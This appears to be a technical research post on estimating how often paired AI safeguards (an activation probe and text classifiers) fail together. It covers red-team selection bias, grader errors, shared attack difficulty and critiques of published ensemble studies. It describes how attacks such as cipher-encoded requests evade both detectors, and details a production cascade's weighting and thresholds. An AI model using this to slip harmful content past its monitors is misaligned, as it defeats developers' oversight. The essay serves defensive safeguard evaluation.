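Suppose red-teamers make 10,000 attacks on two independent safeguards that each miss 10%. Both safeguards miss the same 100 attacks, each misses another 900 that the other flags, and both flag the remaining 8,100. Bounties reward successful attacks, so red-teamers have less reason to save failed ones. If the evaluator receives only the 1,900 attacks that got past at least one safeguard, phi falls from 0 to -0.90.

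| | All attacks | Only attacks that bypassed at least one safeguard | Only attacks that at least one safeguard flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both miss | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Only the probe misses | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Only the text classifier misses | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Both flag | 8,100 | 0 | 8,100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,900 | 9,900 |
| Joint bypass rate | 1% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Product of the separate rates | 1% | 27.7% | 0.8% |
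| Phi | 0 | -0.90 | -0.10 |

Each safeguard misses 53% of the 1,900 attacks. If their failures were independent, 28% of the attacks would get past both, but only 5% do. By Yang's measure, the pair would count as 4.6 independent layers. Excluding the attacks that both safeguards flagged means that phi cannot be positive, however the safeguards behave. In the earlier 1,000-exchange example, where the failures do overlap, the same selection changes phi from 0.23 to -0.69.

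This selection doesn't change the conditional bypass rates, because each is a share of one safeguard's misses, which never include attacks that both flag. Of the 1,000 attacks that bypass the probe, 100 also bypass the text classifier, which gives the correct rate of 10%. But the evaluator no longer knows that the text classifier misses 10% of all attacks, and so can't tell that the failures are independent. To make that comparison, the evaluator needs only a count of the attempts that both safeguards flagged, even if nobody saved the prompts.

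### Harm that both safeguards let through

Live traffic has the opposite gap. If a developer learns of attacks only when a safeguard flags them, the 100 exchanges that bypassed both safeguards are missing from the data. The measured joint failure rate is then zero, however often the safeguards fail together.

Medical researchers face a similar problem, called partial verification, when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients whose first test was positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Among people who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But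 if the biopsied patients are representative of their groups, there are about 67 cancers in the abnormal group and 50 in the normal group, so the scan catches only 57% of cancers.

A developer can make the same correction by asking people to review a random sample of the exchanges that both safeguards passed, but the result then depends on the few misses they find. In the cancer example, finding one missed cancer instead of two raises the corrected figure from 77% to 87%, and finding none raises it to 100%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated a study of 5,000 people in which a tenth had the definitive test. It measured the screening test's overall accuracy about as precisely as a study of 100 people who all had the definitive test.

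Suppose reviewers read 10,000 of a million exchanges that passed both safeguards and find one that is harmful. The best estimate is 100 joint bypasses in the million, but the exact interval runs from about 3 to 560. Reviewers will find more harm if they concentrate on exchanges that scored just below a threshold, and they can correct the estimate for this uneven sampling by weighting each find by the inverse of its chance of selection. In simulations by Cronin and Vickers, the reliability of this kind of correction depended more on the number of missed cases than on the share of people tested. But an attack that thoroughly evades both safeguards scores low on both, so reviewers who concentrate on scores near the threshold will rarely see it.

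Statistical models can estimate the number of joint bypasses without any review, but only by assuming how the failures are related. In the 1,000-exchange example, both safeguards flagged 870 exchanges, the probe alone missed 80, the text classifier alone missed 30, and both missed the remaining 20. If the failures are assumed to be independent, the first three counts give an estimate of 80 × 30 / 870, or about 3 joint bypasses. Fanshawe and colleagues describe another method, which assumes the same odds ratio for sick and healthy patients. For safeguards, this would mean assuming the same odds ratio for harmful and harmless exchanges. The odds ratio in the earlier example of harmless traffic was about 310, which gives an estimate of more than 850 joint bypasses.

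### Exchanges that the second safeguard never scored

A cascade leaves a different part of the table empty. The probe in Anthropic's production system passes only about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier, so there are no classifier results for the rest.

If the safeguards in the 1,000-exchange example formed a cascade, the text classifier would score only the 900 exchanges that the probe flagged, and would miss 30 of them (3.3%). An evaluator who assumed the same rate for the 100 exchanges that the probe missed would expect about 3 joint bypasses, but the text classifier would miss 20. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* states the general rule that if two tests are positively dependent, the second is more sensitive among patients who tested positive on the first than among those who tested negative. The text classifier therefore looks better in a cascade's logs than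 it would be on the attacks that get past the probe.

From those logs alone, the number of joint bypasses could be anything from 0 to 100. Fanshawe and colleagues suggest recalculating the result under low, moderate and high correlation when no data on the dependence exist. This shows whether a decision to deploy depends on the joint rate, although the true rate remains unknown.

### What to record

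The developer can close most of these gaps by running red-teaming with both safeguards scoring everything in a record-only mode, and by logging every attempt, including those that both flag. The model has to finish each answer even when one safeguard flags it, because otherwise the other safeguard and the grader won't see the full text.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues graded whole answers and counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point. They acknowledge that this may understate attack success, presumably because a flag can come after the harmful part. An evaluator who recorded when each safeguard flags could check how much of the answer had already got through.

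The log should also record the verdicts in their original form. One of Yang's judges answered "review", a request for a human decision, on 47 of the 560 harmful actions. If "review" counts as catching the action, this judge missed 1.4%, and its phi with the other judges was between 0.15 and 0.25. If it counts as a miss, the judge missed 9.8%, and each phi was at least 0.33. The right reading depends on whether anyone is available to review the actions. Yang reports both because the choice reversed five of the study's conclusions.

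The version of each safeguard matters too. For another judge, Yang requested one model, but a different version answered 50 of 112 batches, and usually the only sign was the logged model name. The switch affected 79% of the harmful actions in one collection and 32% in another, so a difference between the collections could have come from the change in model.

Finally, somebody has to establish, without relying on either safeguard, which exchanges are harmful. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test*, a medical simulation study, shows why results from two tests are not enough on their own. It has seven unknowns: the share of patients who are ill, two accuracy rates for each test, and the dependence between the tests among the ill and among the healthy. The test results supply only three independent numbers, so at least four of the unknowns need information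 from elsewhere.

Researchers should also grade flagged and unflagged exchanges the same way. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that checking a test's positive results with a better reference test than its negative results makes the test look more accurate than it is.

### Errors in the harm labels

Alotaibi and Ahmed used a language model to grade whether each attack had succeeded. To test the grader's consistency, they sent it 6,474 pairs of identical requests with its randomness setting at zero, and the two labels differed in 4.7% of pairs. Two safeguards that let through the same answer could therefore receive different labels and wrongly appear to differ. To prevent this, they gave identical answers a single label and took the majority of five judgements. Even so, two separate sets of judgements on the same answers had an average correlation (phi) of only 0.93, so their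 data could not show a stronger correlation than that between two safeguards' failures.

The grader also refused to judge 240 of 8,003 responses, most of which were answers to successful attacks. The study's main attack produced 197 of these refusals, and a grader from another developer scored 152 of the 197 as successes. If Alotaibi and Ahmed had counted refusals as failed attacks, they would have understated the attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for the safeguards that let most attacks through.

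Those false zeros would also have inflated the correlations. The phi between two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model was 0.62 with the second grader's labels, but 0.685 with the first grader's refusals scored as failures, probably because the first grader tended to refuse on the same behaviours in both runs.

One of the two researchers then labelled 618 responses without seeing the grader's verdict or knowing which safeguard was involved. The sample was deliberately difficult, with 341 responses on which the grader's five judgements were split, 197 that it had refused to judge, and 80 on which it was unanimous. The researcher and the grader agreed on 56% of the split responses, which is no better than chance, and on only 79% of the unanimous ones. The researcher counted 494 successes across the sample and the automated graders 402, so the automated labels probably understate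 attack success, at least by this researcher's standard. When the researcher relabelled 124 responses later, 93% of the labels stayed the same.

Substituting the human labels raised attack success by up to 6 points per safeguard and lowered the phi between the two runs from 0.62 to 0.59. Another option is to discard doubtful labels. One of Yang's collections omits the 31 of 224 actions on which two labellers disagreed. This makes the labels cleaner, but it may also remove the borderline cases on which two safeguards are most likely to fail together.

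If one grader labels every exchange in the table, its errors can make independent safeguards look correlated. Suppose two independent safeguards miss 10% and 5% of 1,000 harmful exchanges, and both miss the same 5. The grader also labels 20 harmless exchanges as harmful. Both safeguards correctly let these through, so all 20 are counted as joint bypasses. The table now has 25 joint bypasses in 1,020 exchanges, about three times what independence predicts, and phi is 0.20.

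The grader can also hide correlation if it misses the same disguised answers as both safeguards. For example, it may label an answer in coded language harmless, as the text classifier did, and the answer then drops out of the table. In the original 1,000-exchange example, if the grader overlooks 10 of the 20 joint bypasses, phi falls from 0.23 to 0.11, and the share of the text classifier's misses that also bypass the probe falls from 40% to 25%. The risk is greatest when the grader and the text classifier come from the same underlying model, so it is better to use a grader from another developer and have people check some of its labels.

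Random grading errors lower the measured correlation between two safeguards' failures when the evaluator measures attack success and grades each safeguard's answers separately. If repeated labels differ 4.7% of the time and errors are equally likely on all answers, each label has about a 2.4% chance of being wrong. Suppose two safeguards fail on exactly the same attacks, so their true correlation (phi) is 1. When half of all attacks succeed, the measured phi would be about 0.91. When 1% succeed, false successes would outnumber real ones by more than two to one, and the measured phi would be about 0.28. Real grading errors are probably concentrated on borderline answers, so they would lower the correlation less if most failed attacks end in a plain refusal.

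## Shared difficulty as a cause of correlated failures

Some attacks are harder than others for almost any safeguard to recognize. This alone makes safeguards fail together more often than independence predicts, even if they share no training data, model weights or inputs. So if an evaluator finds that a probe and a text classifier have correlated failures in a fair sample with reliable labels and plenty of joint bypasses, the cause could be a shared flaw, such as wrong labels in the training data of both, or just the varying difficulty of the attacks.

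### When the same attacks are hard for both

Reliability engineers derived this result for N-version programming, in which a system takes a majority vote among separately written versions of a program. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) models the versions as independent random draws from all the programs that programmers might write. Even under this assumption, the versions fail independently only if every input is equally likely to make a program fail.

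The same argument applies to safeguards. A trained safeguard normally gives the same verdict each time it sees the same text, so the chance of a miss is defined across all the safeguards a developer might have trained. Let θ(x) be the share of them that would miss attack x, and suppose for now that θ(x) is the same for the probe and the text classifier.

Averaging θ(x) over all attacks gives the bypass rate p of each safeguard. On any single attack the two fail independently, so both miss x with probability θ(x)². Averaging these squares over all attacks gives the joint bypass rate p12. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, so

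p12 = p² + Var(θ)

The first term is the multiplication claim's prediction. The second term measures how much difficulty varies between attacks. It is never negative, and it is zero only when all attacks are equally difficult.

Suppose each safeguard misses 1% of the easy attacks, which make up 90% of the total, and half of the hard ones, which make up the other 10%. Among 1,000 attacks, the expected counts are:

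| | Attacks | Probe misses | Text classifier misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 9 | 9 | 0.09 |
| Hard | 100 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| All | 1,000 | 59 | 59 | 25.09 |

Multiplying the two safeguards' miss rates gives their joint miss rate within each of the first two rows, but not for the total. Each safeguard misses 5.9% of all attacks, so the joint miss rate would be 0.35% if their misses were independent. The actual rate is 2.5%, about seven times as high, and phi is 0.39.

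Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity* that when one version fails on an unknown input, the failure is evidence that the input is difficult, which makes another version more likely to fail on it too. In the example, 50 of the probe's 59 misses are hard attacks, so the text classifier misses 43% of the attacks that the probe misses, compared with 5.9% of all attacks. Someone who already knew which attacks were hard could not predict the text classifier's misses any better by also knowing the probe's misses.

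Shared difficulty can make safeguards fail together even when each one rarely fails. Littlewood and colleagues give an example in which 99% of inputs never cause a failure and the remaining 1% vary in difficulty. A single program fails on 0.58% of inputs and a pair fails together on 0.37%, about 110 times the rate expected if their failures were independent. Two safeguards that each had a 50% chance of missing any given attack would fail far more often, but their failures would be independent because no attack would be harder to catch than another.

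The formula describes an average over all the pairs that a developer might have built. The failures of a particular probe and text classifier can overlap more or less than this average, or not at all, so the developer still has to measure the pair.

### When different attacks are hard for each

A probe and a text classifier work differently, so the same attacks need not be hard for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions that teams develop by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function. For a probe with bypass rate p1 and difficulty θ1, and a text classifier with bypass rate p2 and difficulty θ2, the joint rate becomes

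p12 = p1 × p2 + Cov(θ1, θ2)

The covariance is positive when the same attacks tend to be hard for both the probe and the classifier, and negative when attacks that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. A negative covariance puts the joint failure rate below the independence prediction, which a variance cannot do because it is never negative.

Suppose 10% of attacks are hard only for the probe, another 10% are hard only for the text classifier, and the remaining 80% are easy for both. Each safeguard misses half of the attacks that are hard for it and 1% of the rest, or 5.9% overall. If misses are independent within each group, then among 1,000 attacks, both safeguards miss an expected 0.5 from each hard group and 0.08 from the easy group. The joint miss rate is 0.11%, about a third of the 0.35% expected if misses were independent across all attacks.

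If half of each safeguard's hard attacks are also hard for the other, the joint rate is 1.3%, nearly four times the independence prediction. Independence holds only if one in ten of each safeguard's hard attacks is also hard for the other, the overlap expected between two randomly chosen groups of this size. Even a modest tendency for the same attacks to be hard for both therefore raises the joint rate above the independence prediction.

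Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. Littlewood and Miller computed one from error-seeding experiment data, but the case was rather contrived. A more dependable benefit of using different methods is that they should reduce a positive correlation. For a veto, Littlewood and Miller proved that it is best, other things being equal, to use every available method and spread the layers evenly among them. Five layers built by three methods should therefore be split two, two and one rather than three, one and one.

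Safeguards often differ in how many attacks they miss, so the one with less correlated failures is not always the better addition. Suppose a developer already has a text classifier with the 5.9% bypass rate above, and could add either a second classifier of the same kind or a probe that misses half of all attacks regardless of difficulty. The probe's failures would be independent of the classifier's, but the pair would miss 2.95% of attacks, while two classifiers with correlated failures would miss 2.5%.

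Giving the safeguards different inputs does not guarantee that different cases will be difficult for them. Engineers give aircraft several instruments that estimate speed or altitude from different physical principles, a practice called functional diversity. Littlewood and colleagues accept it as a way to reduce correlated sensor failures, but they argue that it does not guarantee the same for mistakes in the software that processes the readings. Similarly, a probe and a text classifier receive different inputs, but both have to judge whether the same ambiguous chemistry question is harmful.

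### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of how much difficulty varies in practice, so they tried hypothetical distributions. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which reads simulated radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor.

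Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before it entered the experiment. The tests differed between programs because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a reference program that had already run on several million test cases.

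Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. The test statistic was 100.5, above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

The overlap varied widely between pairs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and an Irvine program failed on all of those and 613 others. If their failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures would be less than one. In another pair, the programs failed 1,149 and 9,656 times but both failed on only 15 inputs, close to the 11 expected under independence.

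About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For example, the specification required programs to check whether three points lie on a straight line. More than one programmer checked for an angle of zero degrees but forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. The omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed on every input that made the second fail. The geometry was easy to get wrong, so programmers could make this mistake independently.

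Another explanation Knight and Leveson suggest is that compilers and tests may remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones. Probes and classifiers could develop the same problem if a developer keeps repairing both against the same red-team attacks. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging programs makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

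### The dispute over the experiment

Knight and Leveson anticipated several objections. Most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degree courses, but the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. The programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, but companies would probably write multiple versions of only the small, critical parts of a system. A million random inputs may look artificial, but Knight and Leveson estimate that a real system would take about twenty years to encounter that many unusual events. They concede that the result might not extend to other applications.

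Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the paper anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse these critics of making inaccurate statements about their work.

The disagreement was partly about what follows if failures are not independent. The original paper advised against using N-version programming in crucial systems until more evidence was available, though it also said the result did not mean the method never works. Littlewood and colleagues write that people often cited the result, particularly in the United States, as a reason to avoid the method altogether. Yet in the same data, systems that took a majority vote of three programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. Some of these trios were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs, so the average is a poor guide to any particular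 system.

In *Software Fault Tolerance*, Avizienis (1990), an advocate of the method, describes how isolating the teams and requiring them to work differently can make their work as independent as possible. Eckhardt and Lee's result shows that isolation alone is not enough, because even teams that never communicate will tend to fail together on difficult inputs. Requiring different methods has a better theoretical basis than isolation because it can change which inputs are difficult.

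### The common-cause bound

Shared difficulty has larger effects when there are more than two layers. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical distribution in which no program fails on 99% of inputs, and between 1% and 10% of programs fail on each of the rest. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would be enough to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but with difficulty varying in this way, it took seventeen programs.

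Adding versions can make a majority vote less reliable, because a wrong majority becomes more likely on any input that most programs get wrong. If any single layer can veto an input, adding a layer cannot increase the number of missed attacks, but the joint bypass rate cannot fall below the share of attacks that get past every layer.

Eslamimehr (2026) turns this into a bound in *SAGE*, a proposed safety architecture for generative AI. Suppose a common cause, such as a gap in the harm policy behind every layer, affects at most a share γ of attacks. On all other attacks the layers fail independently, with miss rates ε1, ε2 and so on. In the worst case every layer misses all the affected attacks, so

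joint bypass rate ≤ γ + (1 - γ) × ε1 × ε2 × ...

If γ is 0.1% and each layer misses 1% of the other attacks, the bound is 0.11% for two layers and just over 0.1% for three. Cutting each layer's miss rate on those attacks tenfold would not take the bound below 0.1% either. To guarantee a joint rate of 0.05% under these assumptions, a developer has to reduce γ, which is why Eslamimehr recommends using different vendors, training data and types of input. The true joint rate may be lower than the bound, since a common cause can weaken all the layers without making them miss every affected attack.

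Results from two safeguards cannot show whether such a floor exists. In the earlier example, each safeguard missed half of the hard attacks. Now suppose instead that 2.4% of attacks defeat every safeguard, and that each safeguard independently misses 3.6% of the rest. The separate rates are again 5.9% and the joint rate is again 2.5%, so the two-by-two table is the same. The difference appears only when the developer adds more layers of the same kind:

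| Layers under a veto | Independent failures | Each layer misses half of the hard attacks | 2.4% of attacks defeat every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 0.35% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 1.25% | 2.4% |
| 10 | practically zero | 0.01% | 2.4% |

In the third column, each additional layer halves the number of missed attacks, but in the fourth column, a third layer catches almost no more of them. An evaluator therefore needs to test at least three safeguards on the same attacks before predicting how much a larger stack would help.

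### Three controls for difficulty

The joint bypass rate is the same whatever causes both safeguards to miss an attack, but the cause affects what a developer should do. If both safeguards learned the same labelling mistake, retraining one on different labels should reduce the overlap, but if the attacks are hard for any safeguard, retraining may achieve little. Alotaibi and Ahmed use three controls to estimate how much of the correlation could be due to difficulty. In this analysis, they count attack success by behaviour.

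One control is to run the same attack search twice on the model with no safeguard and compute phi between the two runs. Suppose there are 100 behaviours, and the attack succeeds 95% of the time on 40 of them and 20% on the other 60. On average, each run succeeds on 50 behaviours, and both runs succeed on the same 38.5. Phi is 0.54, even though there was no safeguard to fail.

This gives a baseline for comparing safeguards. If attack success on two safeguards also correlates with a phi of 0.54, differences between the behaviours could explain all of the correlation. Alotaibi and Ahmed found no pair of safeguards whose correlation was clearly above their baseline. Two safeguards could still share a weakness, because repeated runs use the same attack method and grader as well as the same behaviours. The shared method and grader can raise the baseline and hide a real connection between the safeguards.

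Another control uses success against the unprotected model as a measure of each behaviour's difficulty and asks how much correlation remains after allowing for it. One way to do this is partial correlation. If a is the phi between the two safeguards' failures, and b and c are the phi of each with undefended success, then

partial correlation = (a - b × c) / √((1 - b²)(1 - c²))

For example, if a is 0.5 and both b and c are 0.6, the partial correlation is 0.22. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's data, conditioning on undefended success removed most of the association between safeguards other than the guard model.

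The remainder can be misleading, because one successful or failed run is a crude measure of difficulty. If two safeguards never block anything, attacks on them are two more runs against the unprotected model, so in the example with 100 behaviours a, b and c are all 0.54. The partial correlation is then 0.35, even though the safeguards have no mechanism to share. If the evaluator measures difficulty by the average of ten undefended runs instead of one, the partial correlation falls to 0.08.

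A random-intercept model avoids relying on a single run by estimating difficulty from all the results together. In a simple version, the log-odds that an attack succeeds on behaviour b against safeguard s are

log-odds = α(s) + u(b)

Here α(s) reflects how weak the safeguard is, and u(b) is a shift for the behaviour, assumed to be normally distributed. A behaviour with a shift of 2 has about seven times the odds of success of an average behaviour, whichever safeguard is present. The evaluator fits the model and compares the predicted phi for each pair of safeguards with the observed phi. If the observed phi is higher, the estimated difficulty does not explain the excess correlation.

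The simple version of the model gives each behaviour the same shift for every safeguard, so it leaves out the case Littlewood and Miller describe, in which difficulty differs between methods. If a group of behaviours is hard for the probe and the text classifier but easy for the other safeguards, the model will show an excess of joint failures for that pair. That excess could still come from requests that are ambiguous for both. If every safeguard in the study has the same flaw, the model will count the flaw as difficulty and show no excess.

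Measuring difficulty by how other safeguards perform has a similar weakness. To compare two judges, Yang grouped agent actions by how the other layers had handled them. Yang estimated that difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the correlation between the two judges, depending on the difficulty measure and on what counted as a miss. If all the judges share a blind spot, this method counts it as difficulty.

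An attack's success against the undefended model may also measure the wrong kind of difficulty for a probe and a text classifier that score the same prompts. It shows how easily the attack gets a harmful answer from the model, but the detectors have to recognize the attack. A plainly worded request might be easy to detect whether or not the model answers it, and a heavily disguised one might get past both detectors but confuse the model. After controlling for success against the model, the remaining correlation would still reflect differences in how easy the attacks are to detect.

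Correlation that survives all three controls could therefore have several causes. Alotaibi and Ahmed list the construction of the benchmark, the attack's objective and the shared grader as rival explanations, and their controls address only behaviour difficulty. Changing the suspected cause would give stronger evidence of a shared mechanism. For example, a developer could train one probe on the text classifier's labels and another on independent labels, set both to the same bypass and false-positive rates, and test them on the same attacks. If the first probe shared many more misses with the text classifier than the second did, and the result held over several training runs, the labels would be a likely cause.

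## Measurements on fixed attack sets

Published studies of probes and text classifiers mostly test whether the two together catch more attacks than either alone. This is easier to show than how many attacks both miss, and it can be true even when they miss many of the same attacks.

*Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, made an early claim about whether probes and text classifiers fail together. According to its abstract, the two have uncorrelated error profiles, which makes combining them promising. The abstract gives no coefficient, sample size or false-positive rate for this claim, and "uncorrelated" could mean several things here.

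A measure of shared errors might count missed attacks and false alarms together, which can hide shared misses. Suppose a test set has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless exchanges, and each safeguard misses 100 attacks and raises 100 false alarms. They miss 20 of the same attacks but share no false alarms. Both are therefore wrong on 20 of 2,000 exchanges, or 1%, which is the product of their 10% error rates, so the phi coefficient between their errors is zero. Yet if either safeguard can block an exchange, 20 attacks still get through, twice the 10 predicted by multiplying their miss rates.

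If the claim refers only to missed attacks, its strength depends on the number of joint misses. Yang's equivalence tests showed that a phi near zero is compatible with substantial overlap when it is based on only a few joint misses.

### Anthropic's probe and two text classifiers

In a much more detailed Anthropic study from January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran a probe and two text classifiers on the same set of about 7,000 red-team exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe read the activations of Claude Sonnet 4. The "small" classifier was a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and the "extra-small" one came from an internal model about a third of that size. Each detector had its own threshold, set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat.

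The model's answers had already been recorded, so a detector could only flag them or let them pass. Attack success in this experiment is therefore close to a bypass rate.

Training the probe posed a difficulty, because each label covers a whole exchange while the probe has to score it token by token. An ordinary training loss would penalize the probe for giving a low score to the harmless opening of an exchange that turns harmful later. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues first average the probe's raw scores over the latest 16 tokens. They then weight the loss at each position t by

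w(t) = exp(z(t) / τ) / Σ exp(z(s) / τ)

where z is the averaged score, the sum runs over all positions s in the exchange, and τ, which they set to 1, controls how sharply the weights concentrate. A harmless opening with a very negative score gets almost no weight. If the probe confidently scores part of a harmless exchange as harmful, that part gets a lot of weight, so training pushes hard against false alarms. Attack success was highest without the averaging and the weighting, lower with either one, and lowest with both.

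The probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks when it used activations from every layer, and did worse with fewer layers. It beat the extra-small classifier and almost matched the small one.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues then combined the detectors in pairs by taking a weighted average of their logits (the raw scores before conversion to probabilities) and set a new threshold to keep the refusal rate at 0.1%. The probe and the small classifier together let through the fewest attacks, substantially fewer than either did alone. Combining the two text classifiers improved results only modestly.

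To explain the difference, they compared how the detectors ranked the attacks. The Spearman rank correlation was lower between the probe and the small classifier than between the two text classifiers. They conclude that a probe and a text classifier make "more independent errors" than two text classifiers do.

The measurement does not fully support this conclusion, because a detector that misses about 100 of 7,000 attacks catches more than 98% of those it ranks. Two text classifiers trained in the same way might rank the caught attacks similarly, and the probe might rank them differently, even if all three miss the same attacks.

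The probe in the winning pair let through fewer attacks on its own than the extra-small classifier did, so it might have been the better partner for the small classifier even if its misses had overlapped just as much with the small classifier's. Yang's comparisons of stacks also don't separate the effect of accuracy from that of independence.

A smaller problem is that each pair used the weight that minimized attack success on the same attacks used to score it. If the search included giving all the weight to one detector, a pair couldn't do worse than its better detector on those attacks, so the modest gain from combining the two text classifiers may be partly an artefact of how the weight was chosen. The gain from adding the probe is probably real for this set, because equal weights did almost as well as the best ones.

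### What a gain from averaging implies

Averaging the two detectors' scores can cut attack success sharply even when they miss many of the same attacks. Suppose each detector's scores follow one normal distribution on attacks and another on harmless traffic, all with the same spread. Suppose each detector alone flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges and misses 1.4% of attacks, and the two detectors' scores have a correlation of 0.8 on both attacks and harmless traffic.

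The average of the two scores, with a threshold that again flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges, misses about 0.65% of attacks, less than half of what either detector misses alone. But each detector misses about 40% of the attacks that the other misses, nearly thirty times the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

The average does better because it evens out stray high scores on harmless traffic, so a lower threshold can catch attacks that scored just below both detectors' thresholds. In an extreme case, the detectors could share all their misses, all of them narrow, and averaging would still catch every one.

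Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the text classifiers did, which is weak evidence that the two behave differently on harmless traffic. Part of the ensemble's advantage could therefore come from false alarms that only one of the two detectors raises.

The number of joint misses among the 7,000 exchanges could show whether the probe and the small classifier fail together on this attack set, but the paper does not report it. If each misses about 98 exchanges, there would be one or two joint misses if the failures were independent, about 39 with a correlation of 0.8, and 98 with complete overlap, so even a rough count would distinguish these cases. The count would still cover only attacks that nobody had developed against the combination.

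### From the ensemble to the production system

Anthropic's production system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses the probe both to screen traffic and to help make the final decision. When the probe escalates an exchange, a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 scores it too, and the system computes

final score = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

Suppose the system blocks any exchange that scores above 1. If the probe's logit is 3 and the classifier's is -1, the final score is 1.2 and the system blocks the exchange, even though the classifier alone rates it as more likely harmless than harmful. If the classifier's logit is -3, the final score is 0.3 and the exchange gets through. Either detector can outweigh the other if its logit is far enough from zero.

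The classifier, however, only scores exchanges that the probe escalates, so the joint bypass rate at two separate thresholds is not the bypass rate of this system. A more important figure is the share of attacks that score too low on the probe to reach the classifier. Because the probe escalates about one exchange in eighteen, it should miss far fewer attacks than it would at a threshold that flags one conversation in a thousand.

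Results on the fixed attack set put a rough limit on that share. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested a similar cascade with equal weights and found that it could let through fewer attacks than the small classifier alone, at about a hundredth of the compute. The attacks that only the cascade missed must therefore be fewer than the attacks that only the classifier missed. The classifier missed at most about 100 of the 7,000 attacks, so the cascade must have missed fewer than about 100 that the classifier would have caught.

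In a trial on live traffic in December 2025, the production system flagged 0.05% of queries. An earlier cascade of two text classifiers had refused 0.036%. The production system's higher rate gives it a slight advantage in comparisons of how well the two systems resist attack.

### Other studies that combine or compare the two

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) reused the 7,000 attacks to test probes on smaller open models. It scored probes and fine-tuned text classifiers separately, using a version of AUROC that puts more weight on low false-positive rates. Ordinary AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random harmful exchange a higher score than a random harmless one.

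On the biological test sets, which include the 7,000 attacks, their probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored 82.15% and the text classifier 82.40%. The probe scored higher on chemical weapons (76.33% against 66.39%), and the classifier scored higher on general high-stakes conversations (74.00% against 66.50%). The near tie on biology could occur whether the two detectors miss the same attacks or entirely different ones. The gaps in the other areas are a little more informative, because they suggest that what is hard for one method may be easier for the other. In Littlewood and Miller's model, failures overlap less under that condition. But these are gaps between averages, so they do not show which attacks each detector missed.

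He and colleagues also tested the argument that a disguised request must leave a trace in the activations if the model understands it. They encoded exchanges with five character-level ciphers. When the model could not read a cipher, the probe did little better than guessing, with an ordinary AUROC of about 60%. After they fine-tuned the model to read the ciphers, the same probe reached almost 99% without retraining. A probe can therefore recognize harm in text that looks like gibberish, provided the protected model understands it. A text classifier that had never learned the cipher would probably miss such attacks, so the two could well fail separately on them.

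Three other studies combined a probe with a language-model classifier and found gains. In Anthropic's 2025 study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suggested that uncorrelated errors likely explain their cascade's slight advantage, but they did not measure this. Their harmless test data included many prompts that only look dangerous, so a weak first filter that clears such prompts may help more on this test set than on ordinary traffic.

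The harmful data came from two sources. About 4,000 prompts were disguised versions of a fixed list of dangerous biology questions, and about 2,500 came from red-teamers. A red-team prompt entered the set only if a text classifier had flagged the model's answer as harmful. The set therefore leaves out attacks whose harmful answers that classifier missed, which are the ones a developer would most want to try on a related text classifier and a probe. The red-teamers were also attacking other models and had no access to the detectors in the study.

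At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Most of the settings they compared have overlapping confidence intervals, and they drew the cost curves by trying different thresholds on the test data. Their error measure weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so it can fall even if the cascade catches no additional attacks. They state in the introduction that the cascade misses fewer attacks than the language model alone, but the chart they cite for this shows the weighted error.

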